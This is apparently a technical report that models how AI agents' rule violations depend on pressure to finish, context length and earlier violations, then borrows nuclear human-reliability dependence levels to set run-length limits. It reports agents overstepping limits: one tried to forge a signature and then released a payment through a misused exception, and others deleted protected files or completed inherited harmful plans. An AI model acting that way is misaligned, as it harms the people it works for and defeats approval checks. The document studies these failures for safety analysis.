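|---|---|---|
| Three open models, retention | 18.8% | 56.2% |
| Three open models, release | 66.7% | 97.9% |
| Three open models, sharing | 31.2% | 52.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, retention | 0% | 68.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, release | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, sharing | 0% | 12.5% |

GPT-5.6 Luna broke the retention rule in 11 of 16 runs with added pressure and in none of the 16 runs without it. If a log pooled these runs without recording the pressure, every violation in it would still come from a run with added pressure. If the agent deleted several protected records in one of those runs, the first deletion would appear to have caused the rest, although the pressure could explain them all.

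The user's behaviour can also be a shared cause. Under the same added pressure, the three open models broke a rule in 65.3% of runs when a simulated user told them to just handle it, and in 41.7% when the user kept asking them to justify their actions. An analyst should therefore record whether the task was possible within the rules, what the instructions said about finishing, and how the user responded.

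In Unfinished-Bench, the larger study by Lee and colleagues, pressure to finish raised the share of runs that violated rules stated in documents from 32.2% to 43.6%. Counting violations of user-stated rules as well, half of the additional violations came before the agent had received any reminder, so the instruction at the start was enough to cause them. Adding a line that marked a message as automated, without any request to continue, made no significant difference in 23 of 24 comparisons.

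These results do not show that pressure raised the hazard at each step, because pressure also nearly doubled the median number of tool calls per run. If the hazard were constant and the same in every run, that increase in length alone would raise the violation rate from 32.2% to about 52%, a larger rise than the one observed. This calculation is crude, because the models differ enormously and many of the extra calls may have offered no opportunity for a violation. Even so, an analyst needs to know at which step each violation occurred to distinguish greater risk per step from longer exposure.

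Pressure can also increase during a run, and a separate intercept for each run would not account for this. In Unfinished-Bench, the reminders came only when an agent stopped before completing the task, so an agent that kept to the rule and stopped faced more pressure to break it. In one run, Gemma 4 12B had to make a research payment that needed two signatures but had only one. It tried to sign under an authorised person's name, but the tool rejected this. The model then stopped and reported that the payment was waiting. After a second reminder, it released the payment through an exception meant for payments that a bank had returned.

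In a log, this would look like an attempted forgery followed by an unauthorised payment. The attempt might have made the agent more willing to misuse the exception, or the reminders might have done so on their own. One run cannot show which, but a researcher could find out by continuing the run many times from the same point, with the reminders unchanged but the forgery attempt edited out of half the copies.

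## Experiments on long context and earlier violations

Editing a run's history can also separate the effect of an earlier violation from that of a long context. Ordinary logs rarely allow this, because both the context and the number of past violations grow as a run continues. In 400-step runs of the office agent with a constant hazard of 0.002, the average position of steps before a first violation is step 174, and that of steps after it is step 259. If the hazard instead rises with context length, the later steps will look riskier even if the violation had no effect. A regression can compare steps with equal context length, but differences between tasks would still bias the comparison.

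### Holding the length fixed

Suppose a researcher saves the office agent's run at step 200, ten steps after it deleted a ledger without approval. The researcher makes a second copy in which the agent asked first and the manager agreed, and trims the wording so that both copies have the same number of tokens. The ledger is gone in both copies, so the files are consistent with each transcript. The researcher then continues each copy many times and counts how many continuations contain a new violation. The task, the length and the files are the same, so any difference beyond chance comes from the edit.

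Repeating this with a shorter history from the same job shows the effect of length. The violation has to be equally far back in both versions, or an effect that fades with time would look like an effect of length. The table gives the share of 20-step continuations with a new violation if the hazard is normally 0.002, a past violation raises it to 0.05, and a long context raises it to 0.01.

| Account | Short, clean | Long, clean | Short, with violation | Long, with violation |
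|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 4% | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| Escalation | 4% | 4% | 64% | 64% |
| Context drift | 4% | 18% | 4% | 18% |

Twenty continuations of each copy would be enough to detect escalation this strong, since about 13 from the other copy would contain a violation, compared with 1 from the clean copy. Detecting a doubling of the hazard from 0.002 to 0.004 would take about 600 continuations of each. The researcher also needs to use many different tasks, because one saved run may be unusual. Testing more than two lengths is necessary to see whether the hazard climbs steadily or jumps at some point.

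*Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) describes several such edits, including repairing an error in the record, adding one where none occurred, and substituting harmless text of the same length. It also points out a limit of the method. If the office agent's violation was to switch off the approval check, repairing the record but leaving the check disabled creates a situation that would hardly ever arise. Holding the surroundings fixed measures only the violation's influence through the context. To measure its total effect, the researcher has to branch the run before the violation and let the files diverge.

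Restoring a saved run might itself change what the agent does, so some restored copies should continue unedited as a baseline. Causal Agent Replay, a tool that edits one step and reruns the rest, reports no such baseline.

### Past mistakes in a running sum

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) used edited histories to study arithmetic errors. Each model received a list of 100 common words, each paired with a number between −99 and 99. At every turn, the model got one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Five of the seven open models in the basic test were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best model, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs.

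A turn counted as correct if the model changed its previous total by the right amount, even if that total was already wrong. An early mistake therefore didn't automatically make later turns wrong, although it could in Mittal's tasks.

Sinha and colleagues then replaced the models' past answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy was lower than at the start even when the history had no errors, which is an effect of length. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors in the history rose. They call this second effect self-conditioning, and it is a form of state dependence.

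The error-free condition also measures the hazard of a first error at turn 100. Every run contributes to this estimate, not just those that made no errors in the first 99 turns.

Larger models lost less accuracy as the history grew. Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, each with over 200 billion parameters and answering without reasoning, were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct. Their accuracy still fell as the researchers added errors to the history. This resembles the escalating version of the office agent, but the experiment varied the share of wrong answers across a long history, so it doesn't show how much a single mistake raises the hazard.

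Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering showed no self-conditioning, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations. Reinforcement learning may have trained these models to solve the task instead of continuing the pattern in their context, or the models may treat each turn separately because the software removes their reasoning from earlier turns. The models did not refer to earlier answers in their reasoning. They did not need to, because they could recalculate the total from the words, which were all still in the context. An office agent often has to read its past actions to know what remains to be done, so reasoning may protect it less.

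Asking ordinary Gemma3 models to think step by step did not stop them from self-conditioning when the history contained artificial reasoning with errors. Such histories are difficult to edit, because changing only the answer leaves correct reasoning next to a wrong result, and the model may react to the contradiction. An experimenter who inserts a violation into an agent's record therefore also has to rewrite the reasoning around it.

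Sinha and colleagues also read annotated records of failed runs from three agent benchmarks. They judged that about 20% of the failures in GAIA, 33% in WebShop and 48% in ALFWorld resembled self-conditioning, for example because the agent kept repeating an unsuccessful search. A hard task could also produce the same pattern.

*Pigeonholing* (2026) found a similar effect on question answering. Wrong answers in the conversation reduced performance by 10% to 62%, and models became more susceptible as the number of turns with mistakes grew. The inserted mistakes came at random from the multiple-choice options, so the effect doesn't depend on mistakes the model would have made itself. However, the paper compared these conversations with ones that had no bad turns, so the histories with more mistakes were also longer.

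When models in that study answered wrongly, they often repeated a wrong answer from the conversation. *Feedback That Backfires* measured how much of this kind of repetition is copying. In six small models, the text of a failed tool call accounted for 83% of the increased tendency to write that call again, while the error message accounted for little. An agent that retries a deletion for this reason has not necessarily become more willing to delete other files. Experiments on violations should therefore count repeats of the inserted action separately from new violations.

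### Drift without earlier errors

*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) reports a longer test of task errors, in which Qwen3-8B kept a ledger for 400 steps without reasoning. For each record, the model wrote a running count, a code and a sum, and had to flag any repeated code. Its answers stayed in its context.

The hazard of an error in flagging duplicates rose from 0.0019 in the first 200 steps to 0.011 in the second 200. Part of this rise came from later duplicates being harder to catch, because a code can only reappear after 150 or 300 steps late in a run. Among codes that reappeared after 5 or 40 steps, the model missed 7 of 120 in the first half and 4 of 100 in the second. A study of violations would have a similar problem if later steps depended on approvals given further back.

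False alarms also increased, from 1 in 3,860 new codes to 39 in 3,740. Either the longer context or the growing number of codes to remember could explain that. When Serval counted only steps with no earlier error of any kind, the hazard still rose, from 3 errors in 2,682 steps to 5 in 385. Earlier errors therefore probably don't explain the whole increase in hazard, although the counts are small.

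Extra text had a much larger effect on the running count. The model made no counting error in 8,000 steps without it, but the count went wrong in all 20 runs when Serval placed a block of irrelevant text before every record. Length alone is a poor measure of the context's effect on an agent, since this block made the prompt only about 14% longer at step 100, and a shorter block listing the codes already seen led to counting errors sooner.

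A 200-step follow-up tested whether a reminder would help. With the irrelevant block, the count went wrong in 15 of 20 runs. Adding the correct count before each record reduced this to zero. With neutral text of the same length instead, 19 runs had an error.

Serval also added 10 to one recorded count, and the model continued from the wrong number in all 20 runs. Like the office agent's confidential folder that stayed public, this is one lasting error rather than escalation.

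### A rule stated long ago

Shen and colleagues found that reminders had a similar effect on rule violations. Their benchmark, SCARBench, has 103 scenarios in which the agent must do one thing before another. In one, a user asks the agent to back up a data file before deleting it. After 84 messages about Kyoto, the Japanese writing system and Bauhaus architecture, the user asks the agent to resume the task.

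Each scenario has four versions. The history is either short or about 6,000 tokens longer, and the final request either repeats the rule or leaves it only in the earlier conversation. The table gives the share of runs in which the agent finished the task while breaking the rule.

| Model | Short, rule repeated | Short, rule only in history | Long, rule repeated | Long, rule only in history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
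| GPT-5.5 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 12.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.2% | 9.7% |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 8.9% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.9% | 9.7% |
| Qwen-3.6 | 5.8% | 5.8% | 0.6% | 9.5% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2.5% | 4.1% | 2.5% | 31.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.0% | 4.9% | 17.5% | 25.0% |

GPT-5.5 broke the rule in 12.4% of runs when the history was long and the user didn't repeat the rule, and in 1.0% when only one of these was true. No history contained an earlier violation, so escalation cannot explain the increase. The rule was still in the context, and the model nearly always followed it when the user repeated it. The increase is context drift, and it depends on where the rule appears as well as on the length of the history.

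Most of the other models show the same pattern. The result for Qwen-3.6 is less clear, because it broke the rule in 5.8% of short runs whether or not the user repeated the rule. Llama-3.1-8B often broke the rule in long runs even after a reminder. It also made no meaningful progress in half of the long runs without a reminder, so its results are weak evidence about more capable agents.

Each scenario has essentially one dangerous action, so these percentages are close to the hazard per opportunity. If every opportunity carried the same risk, a run with ten of them would have a 73% chance of at least one violation at GPT-5.5's highest rate and a 10% chance at its lowest.

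The experiment used only one long context length, so it cannot show how the hazard changes as a context grows to hundreds of thousands of tokens. Off-topic conversation also differs from a long record of work, which might contain many examples of the agent following the rule. A fifth version with the same total length, but with an earlier deletion made without a backup, would test for escalation in the same scenarios.

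### Harmful actions on the record

Rodríguez Salgado gave models a history containing harmful actions. Each of 100 scenarios told the model that it had recently taken three such actions, such as buying a leaked exam and using it to plan its studying. The model then chose from two safe options and two harmful ones. The system prompt was either neutral or had an added sentence telling the model to stay consistent with its earlier strategy. The study covered 17 models, eight of which appear in the table.

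| Model | Harmful choices, neutral prompt | Harmful choices, told to stay consistent |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 98% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 91% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 14% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 96% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 4% | 7% |
| Qwen 3.6 Max Preview | 17% | 92% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 48% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 76% | 100% |

Under the neutral prompt, six of the 17 models made no harmful choice in 100 scenarios, even with three harmful actions already on the record. The upper limit on each model's rate of harmful choices is about 3%.

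For the other models, the effect of the record under the neutral prompt cannot be determined, because the study ran all-safe histories only with the consistency instruction. In that condition, no model chose a harmful option more than 8% of the time. But telling a model to stay consistent with safe behaviour pushes it towards safety, so this is a poor baseline for the neutral prompt. The order of the options also affected the results. When Rodríguez Salgado rearranged them, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's rate of harmful choices under the neutral prompt fell from 76% to 47%.

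With the consistency instruction, earlier harmful actions raised the rate of further harmful choices. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview went from 4% harmful choices after an all-safe history to 100% after a single harmful action. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 44% after one harmful action and 98% after two. GPT-5.5 stayed at or below 3% after one and rose to 76% after two. These models would need different escalation curves, and a curve with one jump after the first violation would fit GPT-5.5 poorly. The harmful actions seem always to have come last in the sequence, so the results don't show whether their influence fades.

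The rates are rough. Claude Opus 4.7 chose a harmful option in 91% of scenarios in the main test but about 70% in the test that varied the number of harmful actions, although both tests included the condition with three such actions. Each figure is based on one answer per scenario. The models named an action but did not carry it out, and reasoning was switched off wherever possible. Since reasoning removed self-conditioning in the running-sum task, these rates may not apply to agents that reason before they act.

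### Taking over a harmful plan

*Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that carried out their actions, using 20 scenarios called RogueHandoff-20. The scenarios covered jobs such as handling refunds, releasing software and preserving legal records. A run counted as harmful only if the agent made a forbidden change and the simulated service accepted it.

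The researchers used a Qwen model with weakened safeguards to start each harmful job. It read the request, made two permitted calls to look up information and wrote a forbidden call, which the software did not execute. The agent under test then received this history as if it were its own, followed by the message "Continue". In a second condition, the agent received the harmful request directly, and in a third, it received a legitimate task.

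| Model | Legitimate task | Direct harmful request | Inherited harmful run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 90% | 95% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 5% | 40% | 85% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0% | 10% | 40% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0% | 20% | 55% |

The inherited run includes the harmful request, so comparing it with legitimate tasks mixes the effects of the request and the past actions. Comparing the last two columns is more informative. For DeepSeek V4 Flash, nine scenarios changed from harmless to harmful and none the other way. For Qwen3.8-27B, which usually obeyed the direct request, two became harmful and one became harmless. For a model labelled GPT-5.5, which the researchers reached through a third-party service, behaviour changed to harmful in five of 18 scenarios and to harmless in none.

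Wu and colleagues did not include a harmless history of the same length, so they cannot separate the effect of the forbidden call from that of the extra text or the instruction to continue. When GLM-5.3 Flash received only part of the inherited run, six of 60 runs were harmful. All six were among the 22 in which the shortened history still included a complete tool call; the other 38 histories broke off in the middle of text. The researchers did not choose these endings at random, so the result only suggests that the tool call mattered. DeepSeek V4 Flash did no harm after a shortened history, but its runs timed out or ended without a resolution, so it never completed the task safely either.

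In these histories the violation was about to happen. The results therefore concern whether an agent will complete a violation in progress, such as whether the office agent would delete a ledger if it resumed from a context saved just after it decided to. They don't show whether it would go on to delete a second one.

### Permitted actions as precedents

Past actions can raise the risk even when all of them were allowed. In the main experiment by Tian and colleagues, 13 small open models each worked through queues of ten items. Two versions of a queue differed only in the third item, which was either an ordinary file or one whose legal hold had been lifted. The agent was allowed to delete either file. The seventh item was a file still on legal hold, so deleting it was a violation.

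Violations became more common in every model when the third item was the file with the lifted hold. Nemotron-3.5 went from 5% of runs to 53%, and Qwen3.5-4B from 1% to 30%. In the least affected model, Seed-OSS-36B, the increase from 0 to 4 violations in 1,536 runs could be chance. The paper reports each model at the sampling settings that produced the largest effect, so typical effects may be smaller.

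One precedent was enough to produce the effect, and three more added little. The effect persisted when several ordinary items followed the precedent. This looks more like a single lasting jump in the hazard than a self-exciting process. Writing each item's status beside it removed at least 87% of the effect in every model the researchers tested this way. The main experiment ran with reasoning switched off, but four models showed the same pattern with it on in a telecom task. They were more likely to break the rules by lifting a phone line's suspension if they had just correctly lifted a similar one.

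The researchers also sent the same request in ten separate sessions. After a precedent, the most affected model deleted the restricted file or committed an equivalent violation in at least one of the ten sessions for about three quarters of the items. If every item had a risk near the 53% rate per run, ten sessions would almost certainly include a violation, so the risk probably differs a great deal between items.

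This finding complicates the study of violations in two ways. A regression that records only past violations could not distinguish the two versions of the queue, so it could not identify the cause. And if the clean copy in the edited-history design contains an approved deletion, that deletion might raise the hazard too. Comparing it with the copy that contains a violation would then understate the violation's effect. Adding a third copy with no deletion would reveal this. The finding also gives reason to doubt that a growing record of approved deletions would make the office agent safer, since the agent might instead start to treat deletion as routine.

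### What each study supports

None of these studies compared clean and violating histories of equal length, at several lengths, and measured the rule violations an agent carried out. SCARBench gives direct evidence that context drift can cause violations. The evidence that an agent's own earlier violation makes the next more likely is less direct, because it comes from task errors, choices the models did not carry out, and unfinished harmful plans.

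| Study | What it varied | What it measured | Account it supports, and for which models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sinha and colleagues | Length of the history and share of errors in it | Arithmetic errors | State dependence in models without reasoning, with context drift mainly in the smaller ones; no state dependence in Qwen3 models with reasoning |
| *Pigeonholing* | Number of turns with wrong answers | Wrong answers to questions | State dependence in the models tested, though length also varied |
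| Serval | Irrelevant text, reminders and one wrong count | Ledger errors at each step | Context drift in Qwen3-8B without reasoning |
| Shen and colleagues | Length of the history and whether the user repeated the rule | Rule violations | Context drift in all seven models, least clearly in Qwen-3.6 and Llama-3.1-8B |
| Rodríguez Salgado | Number of harmful past actions and an instruction to stay consistent | Harmful choices, not carried out | State dependence in most of 17 models when told to stay consistent; no harmful choices by six under a neutral prompt |
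| Wu and colleagues | Direct harmful request or an inherited harmful run | Forbidden actions carried out | An effect of a harmful plan in progress in DeepSeek and GLM models; little beyond the direct request in Qwen3.8-27B |
| Tian and colleagues | One earlier permitted item | Rule violations | An effect of past actions without any earlier violation, strong in some of 13 small open models and negligible in others |

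## Borrowing dependence estimates from human reliability analysis

None of these experiments gives a figure that an operator could apply to a different agent, and an agent that rarely breaks rules may never produce enough violations to estimate one. Nuclear safety analysts faced a similar lack of data on how often one human error follows another, but treating errors as independent made accidents look far too unlikely. *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (Swain and Guttmann, 1980; final edition 1983) proposed stand-in values for analysts without their own data. Analysts call the method THERP (Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction).

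### Five levels of dependence

Let P be the chance that a person gets a task wrong when nothing else affects it. THERP has five formulas for the chance that a person who has just made an error on one task also makes one on the next. The table gives their values for P = 0.003, the handbook's general figure for a slip or an omission.

| Dependence | Chance of an error after an error | If P = 0.003 | Two errors in a row, per million pairs of tasks | Compared with independence |
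|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | P | 0.003 | 9 | Same |
| Low | (1 + 19P)/20 | 0.053 | 159 | 18 times |
| Moderate | (1 + 6P)/7 | 0.145 | 436 | 48 times |
| High | (1 + P)/2 | 0.50 | 1,505 | 167 times |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 3,000 | 333 times |

Swain and Guttmann called nine in a million "an unbelievably low figure for most human actions".

Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, point out that all five formulas have the same form:

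a + (1 − a)P

where a is the degree of dependence, equal to 0, 1/20, 1/7, 1/2 or 1. One way to read this is that the first error makes the second certain with probability a, and otherwise leaves its chance at P. When P is small, the result is close to a. The escalating office agent's jump from 0.002 to 0.05 is a degree of 4.8%, or almost exactly low dependence.

Swain and Guttmann chose these values because they gave believable answers. They rejected a logarithmic scale because, at P = 0.003, low dependence would have given only about 40 double errors per million. They also rejected a scale of roughly equal steps because it put low dependence too far from zero dependence, at a 25% chance of a second error.

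THERP also has formulas for a task that follows a success, where the chance of an error falls to (1 − a)P. If both tasks have the same P, the average chance of an error on the second task is then

P[a + (1 − a)P] + (1 − P)(1 − a)P = P

The full model therefore groups errors into clusters without adding any, whereas escalation in the office example adds violations. An analyst who measured an agent's hazard only up to the first violation in each run can use the table's formulas alone. If the hazard is an average over all steps, it already includes violations that followed earlier ones, and using the table's formulas alone would count those violations twice.

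### How analysts choose a level

Swain and Guttmann tell analysts to assume more dependence when two tasks are close together in time or space, serve the same function, or involve people with similar training and status. An analyst who is unsure which of two levels applies should choose the higher one.

They illustrate the levels with a person checking their own tax return. Repeating the sums immediately in the same way has high dependence on the original work, because the person may misread the same badly written digit again. Adding the columns in the opposite direction lowers the dependence. By the next day, the person will probably have forgotten the sums, so arithmetic errors can be treated as independent. But someone who misunderstood an ambiguous instruction will probably misunderstand it again, so dependence for that kind of error is still high or complete.

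In *A Procedure for Conducting a Human Reliability Analysis for Nuclear Power Plants*, Bell and Swain (1983) base the choice of dependence level on a rough estimate of how often one person would catch another's error. In their example, one control room operator works the panels while another is on the phone directing a colleague. Bell and Swain judged that the operator on the phone would notice about half of the panel operator's errors, so they assigned high dependence.

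SPAR-H, a simpler method from 2005, uses a table to set the dependence level. The analyst records whether the two actions involve the same crew, are close in time, happen in the same place, and have new cues between them. In *Guidance on Dependence Assessment in SPAR-H*, Whaley and Kelly (2012) warned that analysts were applying the table too mechanically. Dependence is normal between the small actions THERP covers, such as pressing buttons, but Whaley and Kelly consider it the exception between the events SPAR-H covers, which are made up of many such actions.

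At that scale, they argue, dependence comes from a mistaken understanding that persists. An operator who has misdiagnosed the situation is probably more likely to make another error, but one who understands it and turns the wrong switch is not. New information breaks the dependence only if it changes the operator's understanding. A new crew or a long delay may not break it, because people in the same organisation can share a mistaken belief.

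Whaley and Kelly's worked example is a reactor losing coolant during a shutdown. The crew might fail to recognise the loss, perhaps because they don't believe their instruments. They would then have 70 minutes to start injecting water. Whaley and Kelly assigned this second task zero dependence on the first, because the pumps would begin to malfunction and set off alarms that the crew could not dismiss.

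### What the newer guidance changed

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Integrated Human Event Analysis System Dependency Analysis Guidance (IDHEAS-DEP)* (Kichline, Xing and Chang, 2021) takes a different approach. The analyst asks how the first failure changes the conditions for the second action, instead of assigning one overall level of dependence. The failure may create extra work or leave less time, the same faulty understanding may affect both actions, or the two actions may compete for staff or equipment.

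The analyst begins by checking whether the actions share a system, location, personnel, procedure or period of time. If they do, a quick screening assigns a low, medium or high value to each way in which the first failure could make the second more likely, and leaves out any that the circumstances rule out. The chance of the second failure is then

1 − (1 − P)(1 − d₁)(1 − d₂)…

where d₁, d₂ and so on are those values. A more detailed analysis recalculates the chance of the second failure under the changed conditions.

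THERP's formula is the same calculation with a single value, a. But in practice, every increase now needs a stated reason, which also shows what might remove the increase.

### Criticisms of the levels

Yang and Park report that THERP's values had no documented technical basis, and that analysts went on using them unchanged for more than four decades although the handbook recommended revising them as data arrived. They tried to estimate the degree of dependence from errors that student operators made on a simplified reactor simulator. Their formula is

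a = (m/w − k)/(1 − k)

where w is the number of trials in which the earlier action failed, m is the number in which both failed, and k is the ordinary chance that the later action fails.

For eight pairs of actions, the estimates ranged from 20% to 100%. Each is based on only one or two trials in which both actions failed, out of 12 to 16 trials. The estimates also depend on k, the ordinary failure rate. Yang and Park set k to 0.001, a standard SPAR-H value, because they reasoned that earlier errors had already affected the failure rates in their data. But the students failed one of the later actions in a third of trials, and setting k to a third would lower the estimate for one pair from 53% to 30%. Differences in skill between students could also explain some of the apparent dependence.

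Another objection is that low dependence puts the chance of a second error at 5% or more, however small P is. For an agent with a hazard of 0.00001, this would be a 5,000-fold increase. Swain and Guttmann saw a large increase as an advantage because they distrusted very low estimates of human error. Their argument is weaker when an operator can measure an agent's hazard over many thousands of cheap test runs.

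None of THERP's dependence levels allows an error to make the next one less likely. Swain and Guttmann recognised that people often take extra care after a mistake, but thought such cases relatively rare in nuclear plants. Bell and Swain tell analysts to estimate this effect directly when they expect it. The guidance by Kichline and colleagues covers only increases in the probability of error. Herberger and Boring contrast THERP's levels with the full range of dependence, which includes negative values. An agent might likewise notice that it had deleted something without approval, report it and ask before every later deletion.

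### Applying the levels to agents

All of these methods describe people in nuclear plants, so they apply to AI agents only by analogy. They can suggest which values to try, but they are not evidence about how any agent behaves.

A model taking adjacent steps in the same context, with no new information or reviewer in between, most closely resembles an operator doing two related tasks in quick succession. If the office agent deletes one ledger without approval and the next file on its list is another ledger, high dependence is a reasonable value to try. Retrying the first deletion would not count as a second violation.

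The distinction between a slip and a misunderstanding seems to apply to AI agents too. An agent that misread the status of one file may read the next one correctly, but an agent that has concluded old files need no approval will probably act on that conclusion again. The reasoning in the log may show which kind of error occurred, although agents don't always write down why they acted.

The role of new information also carries over, including Whaley and Kelly's condition that the information must change the agent's understanding. An analyst should not assume independence just because a tool returned an error, since Gemma 4 12B eventually released the research payment by another route after a tool rejected its forged signature.

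"Same person" has no single equivalent for AI agents. A person brings the same memory and habits to both tasks, but an operator can clear an agent's context and keep the model. Clearing the context removes the record of the earlier violation, but the model may still misread an ambiguous rule in the same way.

The same problem arises when another copy of the model reviews the agent's work. Suppose the office agent attempts an unapproved deletion at 0.2% of steps, and a reviewer misses 1% of violations when its errors are independent of the agent's. Violations would then get past the reviewer at 0.002% of steps. With high dependence, the reviewer would miss about half of the violations, so they would get past it at 0.1% of steps, fifty times as often.

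Closeness in time is a weaker guide for agents than for people, because people forget, while a violation stays in the agent's context until something removes it. Tian and colleagues found that a permitted action could still affect an agent after several unrelated items. In THERP, only the immediately preceding task matters, so a violation's effect ends after one correct action, which may be much too soon for an agent. Closeness in space matters for people partly because moving brings new information. For an agent, working in the same folder or with the same tool is at best a loose equivalent. The handbook's error rates and its adjustments for stress and protective clothing should not carry over to agents.

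A THERP level also doesn't separate state dependence from heterogeneity. Swain and Guttmann distinguished errors that directly affect the next task from errors with a shared cause, but saw little practical use in the distinction and covered both with one level. That is acceptable for predicting how many violations a run will contain, but not for deciding whether to reset an agent's context, because a reset won't help if the cause is an impossible task.

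Whaley and Kelly warn against counting a shared cause twice. If an analyst estimated the agent's hazard from runs under pressure to finish, that pressure is not also a reason to assume more dependence.

### Using the levels as a range

An analyst who cannot justify a single level of dependence can try several and see whether the decision changes. Swain and Guttmann did this for a worker who must reset three valves after maintenance. The system works if the third valve and at least one of the other two work. With a 1% chance of error on each valve, changing from zero to high dependence raised the chance of system failure from 1.1% to 1.4%. With a 5% chance of error on the third valve, the same change lowered the chance of system failure from 5.1% to 3.8%, because dependence also made success more likely after an earlier success.

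The next table does the same for the office agent over 400 steps, with a hazard of 0.002 before the first violation. THERP doesn't cover how long the higher risk would last in an agent, so the table shows two extremes, one where a violation affects only the next step and one where the first violation changes the hazard for the rest of the run.

| Assumption | Hazard after a violation | Expected violations, effect lasts one step | Expected violations, effect lasts for the rest of the run |
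|---|---|---|---|
| The agent stops breaking the rule | 0 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Zero dependence | 0.002 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Low | 0.052 | 0.84 | 7.0 |
| Moderate | 0.145 | 0.93 | 18.5 |
| High | 0.501 | 1.6 | 63 |
| Complete | 1 | 125 | 125 |

The chance of at least one violation is 55% in every case, so an operator who cannot accept even one does not need to choose a dependence level. For an operator who could accept two or three minor violations, the duration of the effect matters more than the level. High dependence gives only 1.6 violations if the effect lasts one step, while low dependence gives 7 if it lasts for the whole run. That operator should find out whether the agent's hazard is still raised 20 or 50 steps after a violation before measuring the size of the jump. The same range can also help set a limit on run length.

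Even a few violations can lower the upper end of the range. Suppose that in five separate runs the office agent broke the rule once and then complied at the next opportunity. With high dependence, this would happen only about 3% of the time, which makes high dependence implausible. Ruling out moderate dependence in the same way takes 20 such runs, and ruling out low dependence takes 57. These figures assume that dependence is equally strong in every run.

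Once the data include violations that follow others, Yang and Park's formula can estimate dependence directly. If the agent broke the rule again at the next opportunity after 2 of 20 violations, and its ordinary hazard is 0.002, the degree of dependence is about 10%, between low and moderate. The 95% interval for 2 out of 20 is 1% to 32%, so the analyst should still try both the low and moderate levels.

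Applying the same formula to Rahman and colleagues' pooled step-by-step figures for task errors gives 39% for software repairs and 56% for computer use. These results may be inflated by differences between tasks, but they are still a reason to keep high dependence in the range until an operator has data on the specific agent.

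## Choosing how long a run may be

An operator who has estimated an agent's hazard can use it to set a maximum run length, but must first choose which measure of risk to limit. If even one violation is intolerable, the operator limits the chance of any violation, which depends only on the hazard before the first one. An operator who can accept a few violations can limit their expected number or the expected harm, which also depend on what the agent does after the first violation.

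The table gives the longest run that meets each limit for three versions of the office agent, all with a hazard of 0.002 before the first violation.

| Limit | Constant hazard | Self-exciting, fading jumps | Two states, no recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most a 5% chance of any violation | 25 steps | 25 steps | 25 steps |
| At most 0.5 expected violations | 250 steps | 114 steps | 85 steps |
| At most 1 expected violation | 500 steps | 214 steps | 129 steps |

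An operator who doesn't know which model is right can still set the first limit. To set the others, the operator can try a range of values taken from the dependence levels used in nuclear safety.

To limit expected harm, an operator needs an average cost per violation. Suppose 99% of unapproved deletions cost $50 to fix, and 1% destroy the only copy of something worth $10,000. The average cost is about $150, so a limit of $75 per run allows 0.5 expected violations. Severity scores can't replace costs here, because they only rank harms. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) graded harm by coding agents from 0 to 10, with 7 for deleting rows from a production database and 10 for irreversible harm to a whole company, but a 10 may be thousands of times worse than a 7. An operator who has only scores can instead limit the chance of any violation at level 7 or above,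 using a hazard that counts serious violations even when they follow minor ones.

### The limit under a constant hazard

If the hazard is p at every step, the chance of at least one violation in n steps is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Keeping this at or below r requires (1 − p)ⁿ ≥ 1 − r. Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − p), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives

n ≤ ln(1 − r)/ln(1 − p)

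With p = 0.002, a 5% risk limit allows 25 steps and a 1% limit allows 5. When the risk limit r and the per-step hazard p are both small, the maximum run length is roughly r/p steps, so halving the hazard roughly doubles it.

Sinha and colleagues derived the same formula for task errors, assuming that step accuracy is constant and independent and that the model never corrects itself. They round up to find the first step at which success falls below a target, but an operator setting a limit should round down.

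The hazard in the formula must be estimated from steps before the first violation. The escalating office agent averages 0.017 violations per step over 400 steps. Using that average would cut the 5% limit from 25 steps to 3. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) reports a similar problem with task errors in games, where multiplying average step reliabilities understated the chance of any error-free start longer than a few steps.

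Mittal recommends the opposite, a shorter limit than the constant-hazard estimate gives, because step accuracy fell during runs. But that fall includes steps after the first error, and a constant-hazard limit is too long only if the hazard rises in runs that have had no error yet.

### Allowing for uncertainty in the estimate

A limit based on the best estimate of the hazard will be too long about half the time. A safer limit uses the upper end of the estimate's confidence interval. Every row below has the same best estimate, 0.002, but a different amount of data. The upper bounds are one-sided 95% confidence bounds.

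| First violations | Clean steps observed | Upper bound on hazard | 5% limit | 1% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,000 | 0.0063 | 8 steps | 1 step |
| 20 | 10,000 | 0.0029 | 17 steps | 3 steps |
| 200 | 100,000 | 0.0022 | 22 steps | 4 steps |

If the logs contain no violations, the zero-event bound with a 5% limit requires about 58 clean steps of evidence for each step allowed in a run, so 3,000 clean steps support runs of 51 steps. These figures assume that every run has the same hazard. If the hazard varies between runs, the analyst should resample whole runs.

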